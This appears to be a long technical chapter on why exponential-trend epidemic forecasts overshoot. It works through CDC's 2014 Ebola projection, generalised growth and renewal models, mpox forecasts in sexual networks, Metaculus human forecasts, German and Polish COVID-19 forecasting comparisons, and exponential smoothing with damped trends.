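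The projection then holds the shares fixed, so each case keeps infecting the same number of others and the total grows exponentially. The model reduces transmission as people run out of susceptible contacts, but the effect is small until 40% to 50% of the population has caught the disease. A two-parameter trend gives nearly the same answer. Starting from 2,667 cases, doubling every 20 days for 145 days gives 406,000 cases, and a doubling time just under 19 days gives 550,000.

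The team based its correction for unreported cases on hospital bed use. The model implied that patients occupied 143 beds in Liberia on August 28, while experts estimated 320, a ratio of 2.2. The team settled on a factor of about 2.5 and applied it to both countries. Multiplying every count by the same factor does not change the growth rate, so the correction raised the published figure without changing how fast the forecast went wrong.

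The model did well at short horizons. It was 9% too high for Liberia eleven days ahead and 7% too low for Sierra Leone sixteen days ahead. Five months ahead, it was far too high. WHO had counted 8,478 cases in Liberia and 10,340 in Sierra Leone by January 21, according to the US foreign aid agency (USAID, 2015), for a total of 18,818 against the projected 550,000. The projection needed an average growth rate of 0.037 per day, but the actual average was 0.013. By the overshoot formula, that gap of 0.023 compounds to a factor of 29 over 145 days.

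The projection of 1.4 million cases should be compared with a count that is also corrected for underreporting. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (January 2015) lowered the correction factors to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone because reporting had improved. With those factors, the January total is about 33,400 cases, and the projection was 42 times too high.

CDC's update also splits the result by country, as of December 27:

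| | Projected | Reported | Projected ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.81 |

The overshoot therefore came entirely from Liberia. Sierra Leone's count doubled every 39 days on average over those four months, which was within the range CDC had measured in August, and the projection for Sierra Leone was somewhat too low. A count doubles only three times in four months at that pace, compared with seven times at Liberia's.

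Weekly Ebola cases in Liberia had stopped growing by the time CDC released its projection on September 23. *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* shows Liberia's weekly confirmed cases peaking at 364 in the week of September 1 to 7. CDC's later series, which includes probable and suspected cases, peaks at about 600 a week in mid-September. Both peaks came within about three weeks of the last data that Meltzer and colleagues fitted. Their accuracy check for Liberia used the cumulative count on September 9, and a cumulative count keeps rising smoothly for some time after new cases level off.

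### The defence that it was a warning

CDC presented the 550,000 as an estimate of what would happen without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, such as fewer unsafe burials, and not as a prediction. The report adds that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once the promised help arrived. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), issued with the report, describes the estimates as "a warning and a call to action". CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) says the earlier figures showed "what could happen if nothing were done".

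The projection assumed no additional intervention, and that assumption failed. By January 21, 2015, the US government alone had committed $953 million, and treatment units, safe burials and education campaigns had all expanded. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 publications, reports that modelling helped US government decisions at key moments. If the projection made any of the aid arrive sooner, it may have done more good than an accurate forecast would have.

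But the defence doesn't explain the error very well. The projection cannot have caused a peak that came before it. Help and changes in behaviour had already begun in Liberia by August, so the condition was probably false on the day of publication, and CDC had no way to tell. CDC said it lacked the data to explain why cases were doubling every 20 days.

Sierra Leone poses a different problem for the defence. A projection that assumes nobody acts should be an upper limit, since help should only lower the count. Sierra Leone received help, but at the end of December its count was still 24% above the projection.

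The report also includes scenarios in which people respond to the epidemic. In one of them, Liberia starts moving patients into treatment units on September 23 and reaches 70% of patients by December 22. New cases then peak at 1,335 a day. The actual peak was about 600 a week, or 86 a day, so this prompt-response scenario was also roughly 16 times too high. Meltzer and colleagues found that each 30-day delay in starting would roughly triple the peak. That tripling mostly reflects the doubling time, because 30 days of growth at a doubling time of 19 days multiplies any count by three.

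When a projection's condition is not met, the outcome cannot prove it wrong, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how many cases to expect. Readers mostly saw the Ebola projection without its condition. The first sentence of Sheridan's *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015* (2014) calls the figure a worst-case scenario, but the headline leaves that out. *CDC bases infection projections on modeling*, from the trade publisher Relias Media, later described a perception that the high numbers were meant to frighten people into supporting the response. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (2016), the modellers' own review by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, calls for more open communication so that people understand a model's limitations.

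In its list of limitations, the 2014 report suggests that projections of about three months might be more appropriate. At a doubling time of 20 days, cases would still grow about 23-fold in three months, enough to justify building treatment units.

CDC's second forecast, made in January 2015, extended 83 days ahead and gave a range by assuming that 10% of patients a month moved into or out of safe care. Its central figures for March 20 add up to 29,600 cases in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. That was still too high, since the epidemic had only 28,610 recorded cases by its end, but the error was ordinary in size.

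### Growth just below exponential

Forecasters disagreed about Liberia in autumn 2014. That November, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014) published *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, subtitled "Different Models Yield Different Answers for Liberia". Much of the disagreement comes from what the models assume about early growth. Chowell and Viboud (2016) point out in *Is it growing exponentially fast?* that in the standard models, cases must grow exponentially until susceptible people run short or the modeller adds an intervention.

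The generalised growth model drops that assumption at the cost of one extra parameter. With C now standing for the cumulative count, it is

dC/dt = r·C^p

where p lies between 0 and 1. At p = 1 this is exponential growth. At p = 0 the number of new cases per day is constant. At p = 0.5 the total follows the kind of quadratic curve that did well in Blanco and colleagues' comparison of 28 countries.

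Dividing both sides by C gives the growth rate, r/C^(1−p), which falls as the total C rises when growth is sub-exponential. A tenfold rise in the total lowers the rate by 9% when p = 0.96 and by 60% when p = 0.6.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by C^p and integrate. The quantity C^(1−p) then increases by the same amount, r·(1−p), every day, so

C(t) = [C(0)^(1−p) + r·(1−p)·t]^(1/(1−p))

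Here are the totals for an outbreak that starts from one case with r = 0.4:

| | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 16 | 270 | 4,447 | 73,130 |
| p = 0.96 | 14 | 157 | 1,397 | 10,452 |
| p = 0.9 | 12 | 85 | 445 | 1,834 |
| p = 0.6 | 7 | 19 | 40 | 70 |

A change from 1 to 0.96 looks negligible and costs a factor of seven within four weeks.

The table uses the growth rate from the first day, which overstates the error a little because a forecaster would estimate the rate from recent data. If p is 0.96, the total on day 15 is 217 and the growth rate has fallen to 0.323. A forecaster who knows both values exactly and extends that rate for 15 days predicts 27,400 cases by day 30, which is 51% more than the true total of 18,100. A forecast 28 days ahead is 3.7 times the true total. These errors arise only because the growth rate keeps falling after day 15.

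Chowell and Viboud tested this by simulating 500 outbreaks with these values of r and p and Poisson noise. They took five days as one generation, the time from one round of infections to the next. They then fitted an exponential curve and the generalised growth model to the first 15, 20 and 25 days. The generalised model recovered the true r, and its estimates became more precise with more data. The exponential estimate became more biased, because a longer window averages over more of the decline in the growth rate. When they fitted both models to 15 days and forecast the next 15, the exponential forecasts diverged from the simulated outbreaks within a few generations.

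The data there came from the generalised model, which gave it the same advantage that STEM had in its simulation. The exponential curve also fit visibly worse as the window grew, so a forecaster with 25 days of data would have had some warning.

### How fast do real epidemics grow?

Real outbreaks often have a p below 0.96, which means their growth is further from exponential. Chowell and Viboud collect estimates of p from the first three to five generations of many epidemics. The estimates are above 0.85 for plague in Bombay in 1905, influenza in San Francisco in 1918 and smallpox in Khulna, Bangladesh, in 1972. They are between 0.4 and 0.7 for Zika in Colombia, about 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan, and about 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay.

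The district estimates for Ebola average about 0.6 but vary widely. Margibi in Liberia and Bombali and Bo in Sierra Leone grew almost exponentially, while Bomi in Liberia and Kenema in Sierra Leone were near 0.1, which is close to a constant number of cases per day. A national count can double steadily even though growth is slowing in most districts, as long as the virus keeps reaching new ones. Once it has no new districts to reach, national growth slows quickly. This may be part of what happened in Liberia, though we can't tell from the estimates alone.

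In the United Kingdom's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, 10 days of data could not rule out exponential growth, while 20 to 30 days gave an estimate of p near 0.6. That early uncertainty matters a great deal for a forecast. If p is 1, an outbreak with 100 infected farms that is adding 10 a day would reach 1,644 farms after 28 days and be adding 164 a day. If p is 0.5, the same outbreak would reach 576 farms and be adding 24 a day.

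*Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* then compares forecasts 10 days ahead. After the first 10 days the generalised model followed the rise of the epidemic well, while the exponential model got progressively worse as data accumulated. However, new cases in the generalised model never fall, so it cannot forecast a peak. For the period around the peak and afterwards, the study multiplies the right-hand side by a braking term:

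dC/dt = r·C^p·[1 − (C/K)^a]

where K is the final size of the epidemic and a affects when the peak comes. This version gave reliable 10-day forecasts past the peak, but it missed the long tail of about three cases a day that followed.

The value of 0.6 doesn't explain why the curve has its shape. The government banned local livestock movements on February 21 and national ones two days later, about 16 days after the first notification in the data. The study estimates p from 20 to 30 days of data, so that period includes the start of the control measures. A forecaster who treats 0.6 as a natural property of the disease would be too optimistic about an outbreak without such bans.

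Noisy counts make p even harder to estimate. Ganyani, Faes and Hens (2020), in *Inference of the generalized-growth model via maximum likelihood estimation*, simulated outbreaks with p at 1, 0.9 and 0.7, choosing r so that all three reached 400 to 500 cases by day 20. For each they generated 250 series at four levels of overdispersion and fitted the generalised model with a Poisson and with a negative binomial variance. They counted how often exponential growth was classified as sub-exponential, and the reverse. Overdispersion could affect how reliably the two were distinguished, even when the fitted model allowed for it.

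With these settings, the exponential outbreak has 6 new cases a day on day 10 and the one with p = 0.9 has 11. On day 20 they have 121 and 115. With a moderate level of overdispersion (a variance of μ + 0.2·μ²), a day with 121 expected cases has a standard deviation of 55, so the two curves are hard to tell apart. Two weeks later, on day 34, they have 8,071 and 1,429 new cases a day. A better variance model helps the forecast allow for both curves, but it cannot identify the right one.

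### A short window and a constant reproduction number

When the curve's shape is so hard to identify, one option is not to estimate it, but to use only the last few weeks of data and forecast only a few weeks ahead. *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence* (Nouvellet, Cori and colleagues, 2018) proposes a model of this kind. Their team at Imperial College London had supplied regular forecasts during the Ebola epidemic.

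The model rests on the renewal equation, which computes today's cases from the earlier cases that could have caused them:

expected cases on day t = R·[I(t−1)·ω(1) + I(t−2)·ω(2) + …]

I is the daily number of new cases. The weights ω give the distribution of the serial interval, the time between when one person develops symptoms and when someone they infect does, which averages about two weeks for Ebola. R is the current reproduction number. The forecaster assumes R was constant over the last two, three or four weeks, estimates it from those weeks alone, then runs the same equation forward four weeks with that estimate.

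A constant R still means exponential growth or decline, so the model is a log-linear trend with biological knowledge added. That knowledge limits how fast the forecast can rise or fall, because Ebola passes through only about two rounds of infection in four weeks.

Nouvellet and colleagues took part in a forecasting exercise on simulated Ebola data, with four scenarios, five forecast dates in each and a horizon of four weeks. Of the 80 weekly counts, 34 fell inside their 50% intervals and 67 inside their 95% intervals, compared with an expected 40 and 76. The misses were concentrated where transmission changed. In the second scenario, their estimate of R was 1.62 on the first date and 0.89 on the next. Over two 14-day serial intervals, an R of 1.62 multiplies weekly cases by about 2.6 and an R of 0.89 by about 0.8, so a forecast made just before such a change would be about three times too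 high, which is a large error but far smaller than a factor of 29.

The team chose the length of the window by judgement, using simulated field reports on such things as new treatment beds. Their choice usually did better than the window that had best fitted the past. The purely statistical choice did better in the fourth scenario, where the reporting was worst, and in the first scenario a rise in safe burials misled the team into choosing too short a window. Nouvellet and colleagues suggest the model as a natural "null model" for judging others. It is a fairer baseline than a log-linear trend fitted to nine cumulative totals, but it requires the serial interval, which may be unknown for a new disease.

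### Infecting the most connected people first

Mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, spread through Europe and North America in 2022 almost entirely among men who have sex with men. Some of these men have far more partners than others, and survey-based simulations for the United Kingdom imply that about 1% have more than 100 a year. This inequality first speeds up an epidemic and then slows it, even without any policy intervention.

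For example, suppose 9,000 men have one partner a month, 1,000 have 20, and men meet in proportion to how many partners they have. An infected man stays infectious for a month and infects a fifth of his partners. The 1,000 men with 20 partners account for 20,000 of the 29,000 partners counted across all the men, so 69% of early infections are among them. An early case therefore has 14.1 partners on average and infects 2.8 of them.

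By the time half of the busiest men have had mpox, only about 3% of the others have, because each of the others has a twentieth of the exposure. Only 8% of all the men have caught it, but the average case now infects just 1.4 others, because half of the men who would have passed it on most are immune. Once 11% have had it, the average case infects one other man and the epidemic stops growing. If all 10,000 men had the same number of partners, and each early case still infected 2.8 others, the epidemic would keep growing until about 65% had caught it.

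A log-linear trend fitted to the first few weeks would correctly measure the growth that occurs when each case infects 2.8 others on average. A standard SIR model with the right population size would hardly help forecast the slowdown either, because after 8% of the population has been infected, it predicts that the average case infects 2.6 others, not 1.4.

### Five cities

In *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*, Green, Overton and colleagues (2026) tested five forecasting models on the first wave of mpox in Barcelona, London, Madrid, New York and San Francisco, and on simulated epidemics. They made forecasts on ten dates in each epidemic, from when 5% of all infections had occurred to when 95% had. They scored the predicted total for days 22 to 28 of each forecast.

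The log random walk is close to a flat baseline. Its central forecast keeps the logarithm of the count at its last value, and its uncertainty grows with time. The other four models use the renewal equation and differ in how R changes after the last observation. In one, R is equally likely to rise or fall, so recent growth tends to continue. In another, R also varies randomly but has a steady downward drift. In the last two, R falls along a fixed curve to a minimum, which depends in one model on the share of men infected and in the other follows a reversed S-shape over time. All four also reduce transmission as the number of susceptible men falls, but they assume that everyone has the same number of contacts.

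The table gives the mean CRPS in cases. The last two columns cover two sets of simulated epidemics, one in which everyone has the same number of partners and one with realistic sexual networks. Their populations differ in size, so figures can only be compared within a column.

| | Barcelona | London | Madrid | New York | San Francisco | Simulated, equal contacts | Simulated, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
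| Log random walk | 119 | 66 | 88 | 303 | 42 | 429 | 294 |
| R wanders freely | 970 | 381 | 474 | 1,220 | 248 | 86 | 910 |
| R drifts down | 158 | 48 | 57 | 295 | 20 | 249 | 352 |
| R falls with share infected | 137 | 439 | 265 | 970 | 277 | 459 | 156 |
| R falls along an S-curve | 83 | 28 | 56 | 180 | 17 | 400 | 125 |

The model that lets R vary freely was the best of the five when everyone had the same number of contacts, with a fifth of the random walk's error. In the cities, its error was four to eight times the random walk's. Most of that error came from the early forecast dates, before the peak, when the model projected continued exponential growth. In New York its mean CRPS exceeded 4,000 cases around the peak, the score a single-number forecast would get for missing one week's count by that much. A few enormous misses don't fully explain the result, because the model also did worse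 than the random walk in all five cities when Green and colleagues scored the logarithms of the counts.

The model in which R falls as the share of infected men rises worked well in the simulations but badly in most cities. It has to estimate the speed of that fall from the data, and early in a real outbreak the counts are too erratic for a good estimate. Green and colleagues think the model therefore underestimated the speed and its forecasts kept growing for too long. The forecasts improved markedly from the fourth forecast date onwards. The S-curve had the lowest error in every city, though it too overshot early on in New York, where R rose slightly before it fell.

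The simple downward drift came close to the S-curve in Madrid and San Francisco, and beat it in Madrid on the logarithmic scale. It did no better than the random walk in Barcelona and about as well as the random walk in New York. Assuming that R tends to fall therefore helps a lot in some places, and the exact form assumed for the fall adds some further benefit.

However, the test favours such assumptions to some extent. Green and colleagues used only complete first waves, in which R was bound to end up below 1, whereas a forecaster in June 2022 did not know that the wave would end by itself. The counts for London, Madrid and Barcelona are also dated by symptoms or infection instead of by report, and a health department learns the most recent counts only after a delay.

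The results also don't show that the loss of the most connected men slowed mpox. Nothing else could slow the simulated epidemics, but in the real cities men were also getting vaccinated and may have changed their behaviour. Green and colleagues say that telling these causes apart would require other data, such as repeated surveys of partner numbers. The distinction matters less for forecasting, since the growth rate falls in each case.

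### Forecasts by the public, and three weak baselines

McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) compared human forecasts made early in the mpox outbreak with simple trends in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*. They collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people on the prediction website Metaculus between May 19 and July 31, 2022. Five of the six questions asked for a number, such as the total of confirmed and suspected cases in Europe, the United States or Canada on July 1. The sixth asked whether WHO would declare an international emergency, and they left it out of the comparison.

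McAndrew and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts with equal weight and compared the result with three baselines. The random walk predicts that the total will stay at its last value. The autoregression predicts that each week's total will be β times the previous week's. The doubling-time model fits a curve that doubles every 1/β weeks and never falls.

From two to eight weeks ahead, the combined human forecast had a lower median absolute error and a lower WIS than the random walk and both growth models. One week ahead, the random walk did best, even though it predicts no new cases, followed by the human forecast and then the growth models. With only a handful of weekly totals to fit, the growth models probably had very erratic slopes.

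The autoregression is exponential in the counts, although the study describes it as a linear trend. If β is 1.2, a total of 100 becomes 120, then 144, then 173, growing 20% a week. Two of the three baselines are exponential, the third predicts no growth, and the study tested nothing in between.

McAndrew and colleagues' setup of the random walk may also have made its stated uncertainty much too small. They first assume that the variance of the weekly change is around 1, then update that estimate with the data. Suppose a total rises by 100, 200, 400 and 800 in successive weeks. The standard deviation estimated from the data alone is about 460. The starting assumption lowers the best estimate to about 26, so the 95% interval for the next week is roughly the last total plus or minus 50, although the next rise might well be 1,600. Unless they rescaled the counts first, which they don't mention,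 the WIS of such a forecast is almost the same as that of a single number with no uncertainty.

The human forecasts had wide intervals, partly because forecasters entered their predictions for the three case totals on a logarithmic scale. This gave many of the predictions a long upper tail that people may not have intended. Most individuals' central estimates were too low, so the true value often fell in that tail. The wide intervals were a disadvantage at short range. One week before the Canadian question closed, the combined forecast still gave a 10% chance that the total would be 38 or less, although Canada had already reported 260 cases.

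Five questions about one outbreak are a small sample, and only the question that closed on July 31 was open long enough for forecasts seven or eight weeks ahead.

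## Germany and Poland, autumn 2020: three baselines against thirteen teams

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) compared baselines similar to those in the mpox comparison with a much larger set of models. It collected forecasts from thirteen teams between 12 October and 19 December 2020. Whether a team's model looked useful depended heavily on which baseline it was compared with.

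### Forecasts made before the outcome

The teams predicted weekly confirmed cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They submitted forecasts by Tuesday afternoon, using data up to Monday, so nobody could tune a model to the outcome. Weeks ended on Saturday, so the "one week ahead" forecast period ended only five days after that Monday, and the "two weeks ahead" period ended twelve days after it.

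Four days before the first forecasts, Bracher and colleagues deposited a protocol that fixed the scoring rules. It named the weighted interval score (WIS) as the main measure and the median of the teams' forecasts as the main combined forecast, or ensemble. A team that skipped a week received the worst score of any competitor for that week, so it could not improve its average by skipping hard weeks. The study is small, with ten one-week forecasts and nine two-week forecasts for each country and target.

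Case trends changed in both countries during those ten weeks. Germany closed its restaurants on 2 November and announced stricter testing criteria the next day. Poland closed restaurants on 24 October, then made testing easier to get, and closed shopping malls on 7 November, according to Bracher and colleagues' timeline. German cases levelled off in November and rose again in December, while Polish cases peaked in mid-November and then fell.

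### The three rules

The flat baseline repeats the last weekly count. Its stated uncertainty comes from the last five weeks and is the same four weeks ahead as one week ahead.

The follow-up study by Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, describes the extrapolation baseline in full. If the last three weekly counts are in increasing or decreasing order, the baseline divides the last count by the one before and multiplies by that factor again for each week ahead. Otherwise, it predicts a plateau. This is exponential growth with a two-week training window, applied only when the trend is clear.

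The third baseline is exponential smoothing, which updates its estimates of the level and growth of a series after every observation. The version here has multiplicative errors, so the typical error is a percentage of the count rather than a fixed number of cases.

The protocol specified only the flat baseline. Bracher and colleagues added the other two later because they saw a need for comparisons with simple but "not completely naive" methods. The table gives the mean absolute error followed by the mean WIS.

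| | Flat | Extrapolation | Exponential smoothing | Median ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cases, 1 week | 18,475 / 12,998 | 12,016 / 10,522 | 15,383 / 11,014 | 11,534 / 8,094 |
| German cases, 2 weeks | 32,690 / 25,543 | 36,498 / 26,195 | 44,481 / 28,625 | 37,620 / 25,017 |
| German deaths, 1 week | 479 / 263 | 202 / 134 | 238 / 190 | 200 / 135 |
| German deaths, 2 weeks | 835 / 510 | 383 / 246 | 624 / 415 | 334 / 216 |
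| Polish cases, 1 week | 28,164 / 18,119 | 18,311 / 11,917 | 22,497 / 14,100 | 14,196 / 8,862 |
| Polish cases, 2 weeks | 52,890 / 35,107 | 55,060 / 34,212 | 60,079 / 37,980 | 39,829 / 24,620 |
| Polish deaths, 1 week | 437 / 275 | 408 / 286 | 546 / 339 | 215 / 148 |
| Polish deaths, 2 weeks | 834 / 529 | 996 / 702 | 1,371 / 856 | 471 / 289 |

### Better at one week, worse at two

For German cases, the extrapolation's absolute error was 35% lower than the flat rule's one week ahead but 12% higher two weeks ahead. Both results can occur in the same wave. Suppose the weekly counts, in thousands, are 27, 40, 60, 90, 126, 130 and 130, so growth of about 50% a week gives way to a plateau. A forecaster applies both rules after the weeks with 60, 90 and 126.

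| Absolute error, thousands | After 60 | After 90 | After 126 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 1 week | 30 | 36 | 4 | 23 |
| Extrapolation, 1 week | 0 | 9 | 46 | 18 |
| Flat, 2 weeks | 66 | 40 | 4 | 37 |
| Extrapolation, 2 weeks | 9 | 73 | 117 | 66 |

One week ahead, the extrapolation misses badly only once, when the plateau has just begun. Two weeks ahead, the plateau spoils two of its three forecasts, and it applies the outdated growth factor twice. The last forecast before a plateau then dominates the average, just as a single county could dominate the RMSE in the US study. (Scoring logged counts would reduce this effect.)

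For German deaths, the extrapolation's error was less than half the flat rule's at both horizons. Deaths follow cases with a delay that differs from patient to patient, so one week's deaths come from several weeks of infections. This smooths the series, and a sudden stop in case growth affects the death count late and gradually. German deaths also rose fairly steadily for most of the study, so the flat rule's forecasts were repeatedly too low, and at two weeks none of its nine 50% intervals contained the outcome.

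The delay helps an extrapolation only briefly, though. For Polish deaths, the same rule barely beat the flat one on absolute error at one week and was slightly worse on WIS. At two weeks, its absolute error was 19% higher, probably because Polish cases peaked early enough for deaths to turn before the study ended. Case counts can help a model predict such a turn, but the extrapolation uses only past deaths. This probably explains much of why the ensemble's two-week error on Polish deaths was less than half the extrapolation's.

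Late reports can also distort a slope calculated from two numbers. On 24 November, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record. If weekly cases would otherwise have fallen from 150,000 to 125,000, the late reports raise the second figure to 147,000 and the weekly factor from 0.83 to 0.98. The forecast for two weeks later rises from 87,000 to 141,000.

### Structured models that also missed the turn

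The teams' models ranged from simulations of individual people to trend curves, and many also projected growth past the turning point. Forecasts for Germany made on 19 October varied from a return to the low counts of previous weeks to continued exponential growth. Several models had correctly detected the rise, but restrictions and new testing rules flattened the curve two weeks later. It is hard to blame forecasters for missing this, since the measures had not yet been introduced.

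By 9 November the measures had been in force for a week, and the latest weekly count was below almost every model's forecast. The teams' forecasts still differed widely. Some of the slowdown might have come from laboratories reaching their capacity, and Germany's public health institute warned on 18 November that the latest week's count was hard to compare with earlier ones. Many models, and the ensemble, overshot in the first half of November because they adjusted only after the new trend appeared in the data. Bracher and colleagues found that growth-rate models overshot more than other types.

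The next table compares the models' two-week absolute errors for Germany with those of the baselines. An asterisk marks models that missed some weeks and received the worst score for those weeks, so their averages make their forecasts look worse than they were.

| | Type | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epi1Ger | Compartments | 29,190 | 525 |
| EpiExpert | Human judgement | 30,329 | 333 |
| SIkJalpha | Compartments | 30,891 | 600 |
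| **Flat baseline** | | 32,690 | 835 |
| **Extrapolation baseline** | | 36,498 | 383 |
| EpiNow2 | Renewal equation | 37,338 | 376 |
| **Exponential smoothing baseline** | | 44,481 | 624 |
| SuEIR | Compartments | 47,747 | 827 |
| SECIR | Compartments | 51,115 | 768 |
| County-level reproduction numbers | Growth rate | 64,378 | 537 |
| Los Alamos growth rate* | Growth rate | 77,438 | 457 |
| DELPHI* | Compartments | 78,872 | 403 |

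Compartment models are relatives of the SIR model, in which people move between stages of infection. Three of the nine models beat the flat rule on cases. On deaths, all nine beat the flat rule, but only two beat the extrapolation.

Only EpiExpert, the average of forecasts that people entered through a web application, beat both simple rules on both targets. People could allow for the restrictions before the counts reflected them. But knowledge of the restrictions was neither necessary nor sufficient for a low error. Epi1Ger, which ignores interventions, had the lowest error on cases, and DELPHI, which represents them explicitly, had the highest, though its missing weeks may account for part of that.

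The teams did better against the baselines in Poland, where six of the seven models with a two-week score for cases had a smaller absolute error than the flat rule. The same six also beat the extrapolation.

A trend model made the best point forecasts of Polish cases one week ahead. It removes the weekday pattern from daily counts and then extends the trend by a constant amount or a constant percentage. Its average error was 7,633 cases, compared with 14,196 for the ensemble and 18,311 for the extrapolation baseline. In Germany it came second to Epi1Ger. When the teams submitted on Tuesday, the counts for the first two days of the week they were predicting were already public. The extrapolation baseline, as Bracher and colleagues describe it, uses weekly totals and so ignores those two days. The gap between it and the teams is therefore partly due to its lack of recent data, and a daily version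 would have been harder to beat.

### How exponential smoothing works

Exponential smoothing has no training window with a sharp edge. The forecaster keeps a running estimate of the level l and the growth factor b, and the forecast for the next period is l·b. Let e be the relative error of that forecast, so that e = 0.1 if the count comes in 10% higher. The forecaster then corrects both estimates:

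new level = l·b·(1 + α·e)

new growth factor = b·(1 + β·e)

The smoothing parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1 and determine how strongly the estimates react to forecast errors. Older counts lose influence as new ones arrive. The forecast for h periods ahead is the level multiplied by b^h, which is again exponential growth.

With a level of 100, a growth factor of 1.2, α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, the forecast is 120. If the count turns out to be 132, the new level is 120·1.08 = 129.6 and the new growth factor is 1.2·1.03 = 1.236, so the forecast ten periods ahead is 1,078. If the count had been exactly 120, that forecast would have been 743. A count 10% above the forecast raises the ten-period forecast by 45%, because the correction to the growth factor compounds ten times.

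The prediction intervals widen for the same reason. A future error shifts the level once, by α times its size, and it shifts the growth factor for every later period, by β times its size each time. An error k periods before the target date therefore changes the logarithm of the count by roughly (α + k·β) times its size. If the errors are independent and small, with standard deviation σ, the variance of the logarithm h periods ahead is

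σ²·[1 + (α + β)² + (α + 2β)² + … + (α + (h − 1)·β)²]

With σ = 0.1 and the parameters above, the 90% interval runs from the central forecast divided by some factor to the central forecast multiplied by it:

| Periods ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor, β = 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Factor, β = 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Almost all of the widening comes from β, which allows the growth rate to change after the last observation. The intervals for US deaths and the usual standard error of a slope lacked such a term. Exponential smoothing includes one, which soon makes its range too wide to plan with.

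Across Germany and Poland, both targets and both horizons, the smoothing baseline's 95% intervals contained 71 of 76 outcomes, compared with 61 for the flat rule, 66 for the extrapolation and 65 for the ensemble. But its WIS was worse than the extrapolation's in all eight combinations of country, target and horizon, because its intervals were wide and its central forecasts were less accurate. In most weeks, Bracher and colleagues still included it in the ensemble, where its wide intervals offset the overly narrow ones of other models.

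### Ten days ahead for the whole world

The smoothing baseline follows Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*. They published live forecasts of the world's confirmed cases on social media. Every ten days, starting on 31 January 2020, they fitted an exponential smoothing model to the cumulative count and forecast the next ten days. The model's trend and errors were both multiplicative. An additive trend, which is linear growth, sometimes fitted better by the usual statistical criteria, but they rejected it because they thought it safer to err on the high side.

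| Forecast for | Forecast total | Recorded total | Upper end of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 209,000 | 43,000 | 534,000 |
| 20 February | 81,000 | 75,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 March | 83,000 | 88,000 | 600,000 |
| 11 March | 112,000 | 127,000 | 613,000 |

The first forecast rested on ten data points and was almost five times too high. By the overshoot formula, the assumed growth rate exceeded the actual average by 0.16 per day. Petropoulos and Makridakis suggest that the forecast described what would have happened if nobody had acted, while China was building hospitals and restricting travel. They also suspect that the recorded count was too low. The CDC defended its Ebola projection in much the same way, but this forecast looked ten days ahead, and its interval, which started at 38,000, contained the outcome.

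The later errors were 6% to 12% of the total, but about 18%, 43% and 40% of the new cases in each ten-day period, which is what the model had to forecast. The model was still useful, because it missed by 5,500 on 1 March and 15,400 on 11 March, whereas repeating the previous ten days' new cases would have given forecasts about 19,000 too high and 25,000 too low.

Petropoulos, Makridakis and Stylianou (2020), in *COVID-19*, extended the exercise to twelve rounds, through the end of May, and added deaths. Errors in the case forecasts stayed below 3% in the last four rounds, when growth was steady. The large errors came when the pattern changed: in February as China's epidemic slowed, in March as the virus spread through Europe and the United States, and again when lockdowns took effect.

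The 50% intervals contained both cases and deaths in all but one round, so they were far too wide. On 21 May, with 5 million cases on record, the model gave a 5% chance that the total would pass 15 million within ten days. The three forecasters accept that the intervals were too wide, but argue that overstating uncertainty is better than understating it in a pandemic. From April they set a higher minimum for the smoothing parameters, because low values had produced narrow intervals. Low values have this effect because a small β removes most of the widening in the variance formula.

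Testing on global totals also makes the method look better than it is, because adding up many countries smooths the series. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge this smoothing and expect the model to do best at the global level.

### Damping the trend

Multiplicative trends are unusual outside epidemics. Petropoulos and colleagues note that they produce "explosive forecasts" and that most statistical software leaves them out by default. The standard remedy is to damp the trend, so that the growth rate shrinks by a constant factor φ, between 0 and 1, in each period of the forecast. Grabocka, in *Business Analytics*, sets out this version for linear and exponential trends. Instead of b^h, the forecaster multiplies the level by b raised to the power

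φ + φ² + … + φ^h

This sum cannot exceed φ/(1 − φ), so the forecast levels off. With φ = 0.9 the limit is 9, so total future growth is at most what nine periods at the current rate would produce.

The invented city with nine days of counts had a fitted count of 49.4 and a growth rate of 0.1123 per day. Its growth then slowed to zero over three weeks.

| Days ahead | 7 | 14 | 28 | Eventual limit |
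|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 108 | 238 | 1,146 | none |
| φ = 0.95 | 94 | 147 | 251 | 417 |
| φ = 0.9 | 84 | 108 | 129 | 136 |
| Actual expected count | 95 | 141 | 161 | 161 |

With φ = 0.95, the damped forecast is nearly exact for two weeks but 56% too high at four weeks, when the undamped forecast is seven times too high. With φ = 0.9, the damped forecasts are 12% to 23% too low. In a review of exponential smoothing research, Gardner calls a robust method for damped multiplicative trends the field's most important practical advance.

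But nine days of nearly steady growth contain little information about φ, so the forecaster has to choose it mostly by judgement. A damped trend also forecasts too low whenever growth continues, as it did for German deaths. Its growth rate shrinks towards zero without changing sign, so it would have helped with the German plateau in November but could not have predicted the Polish decline.

### Early 2021: the flat rule becomes easy to beat

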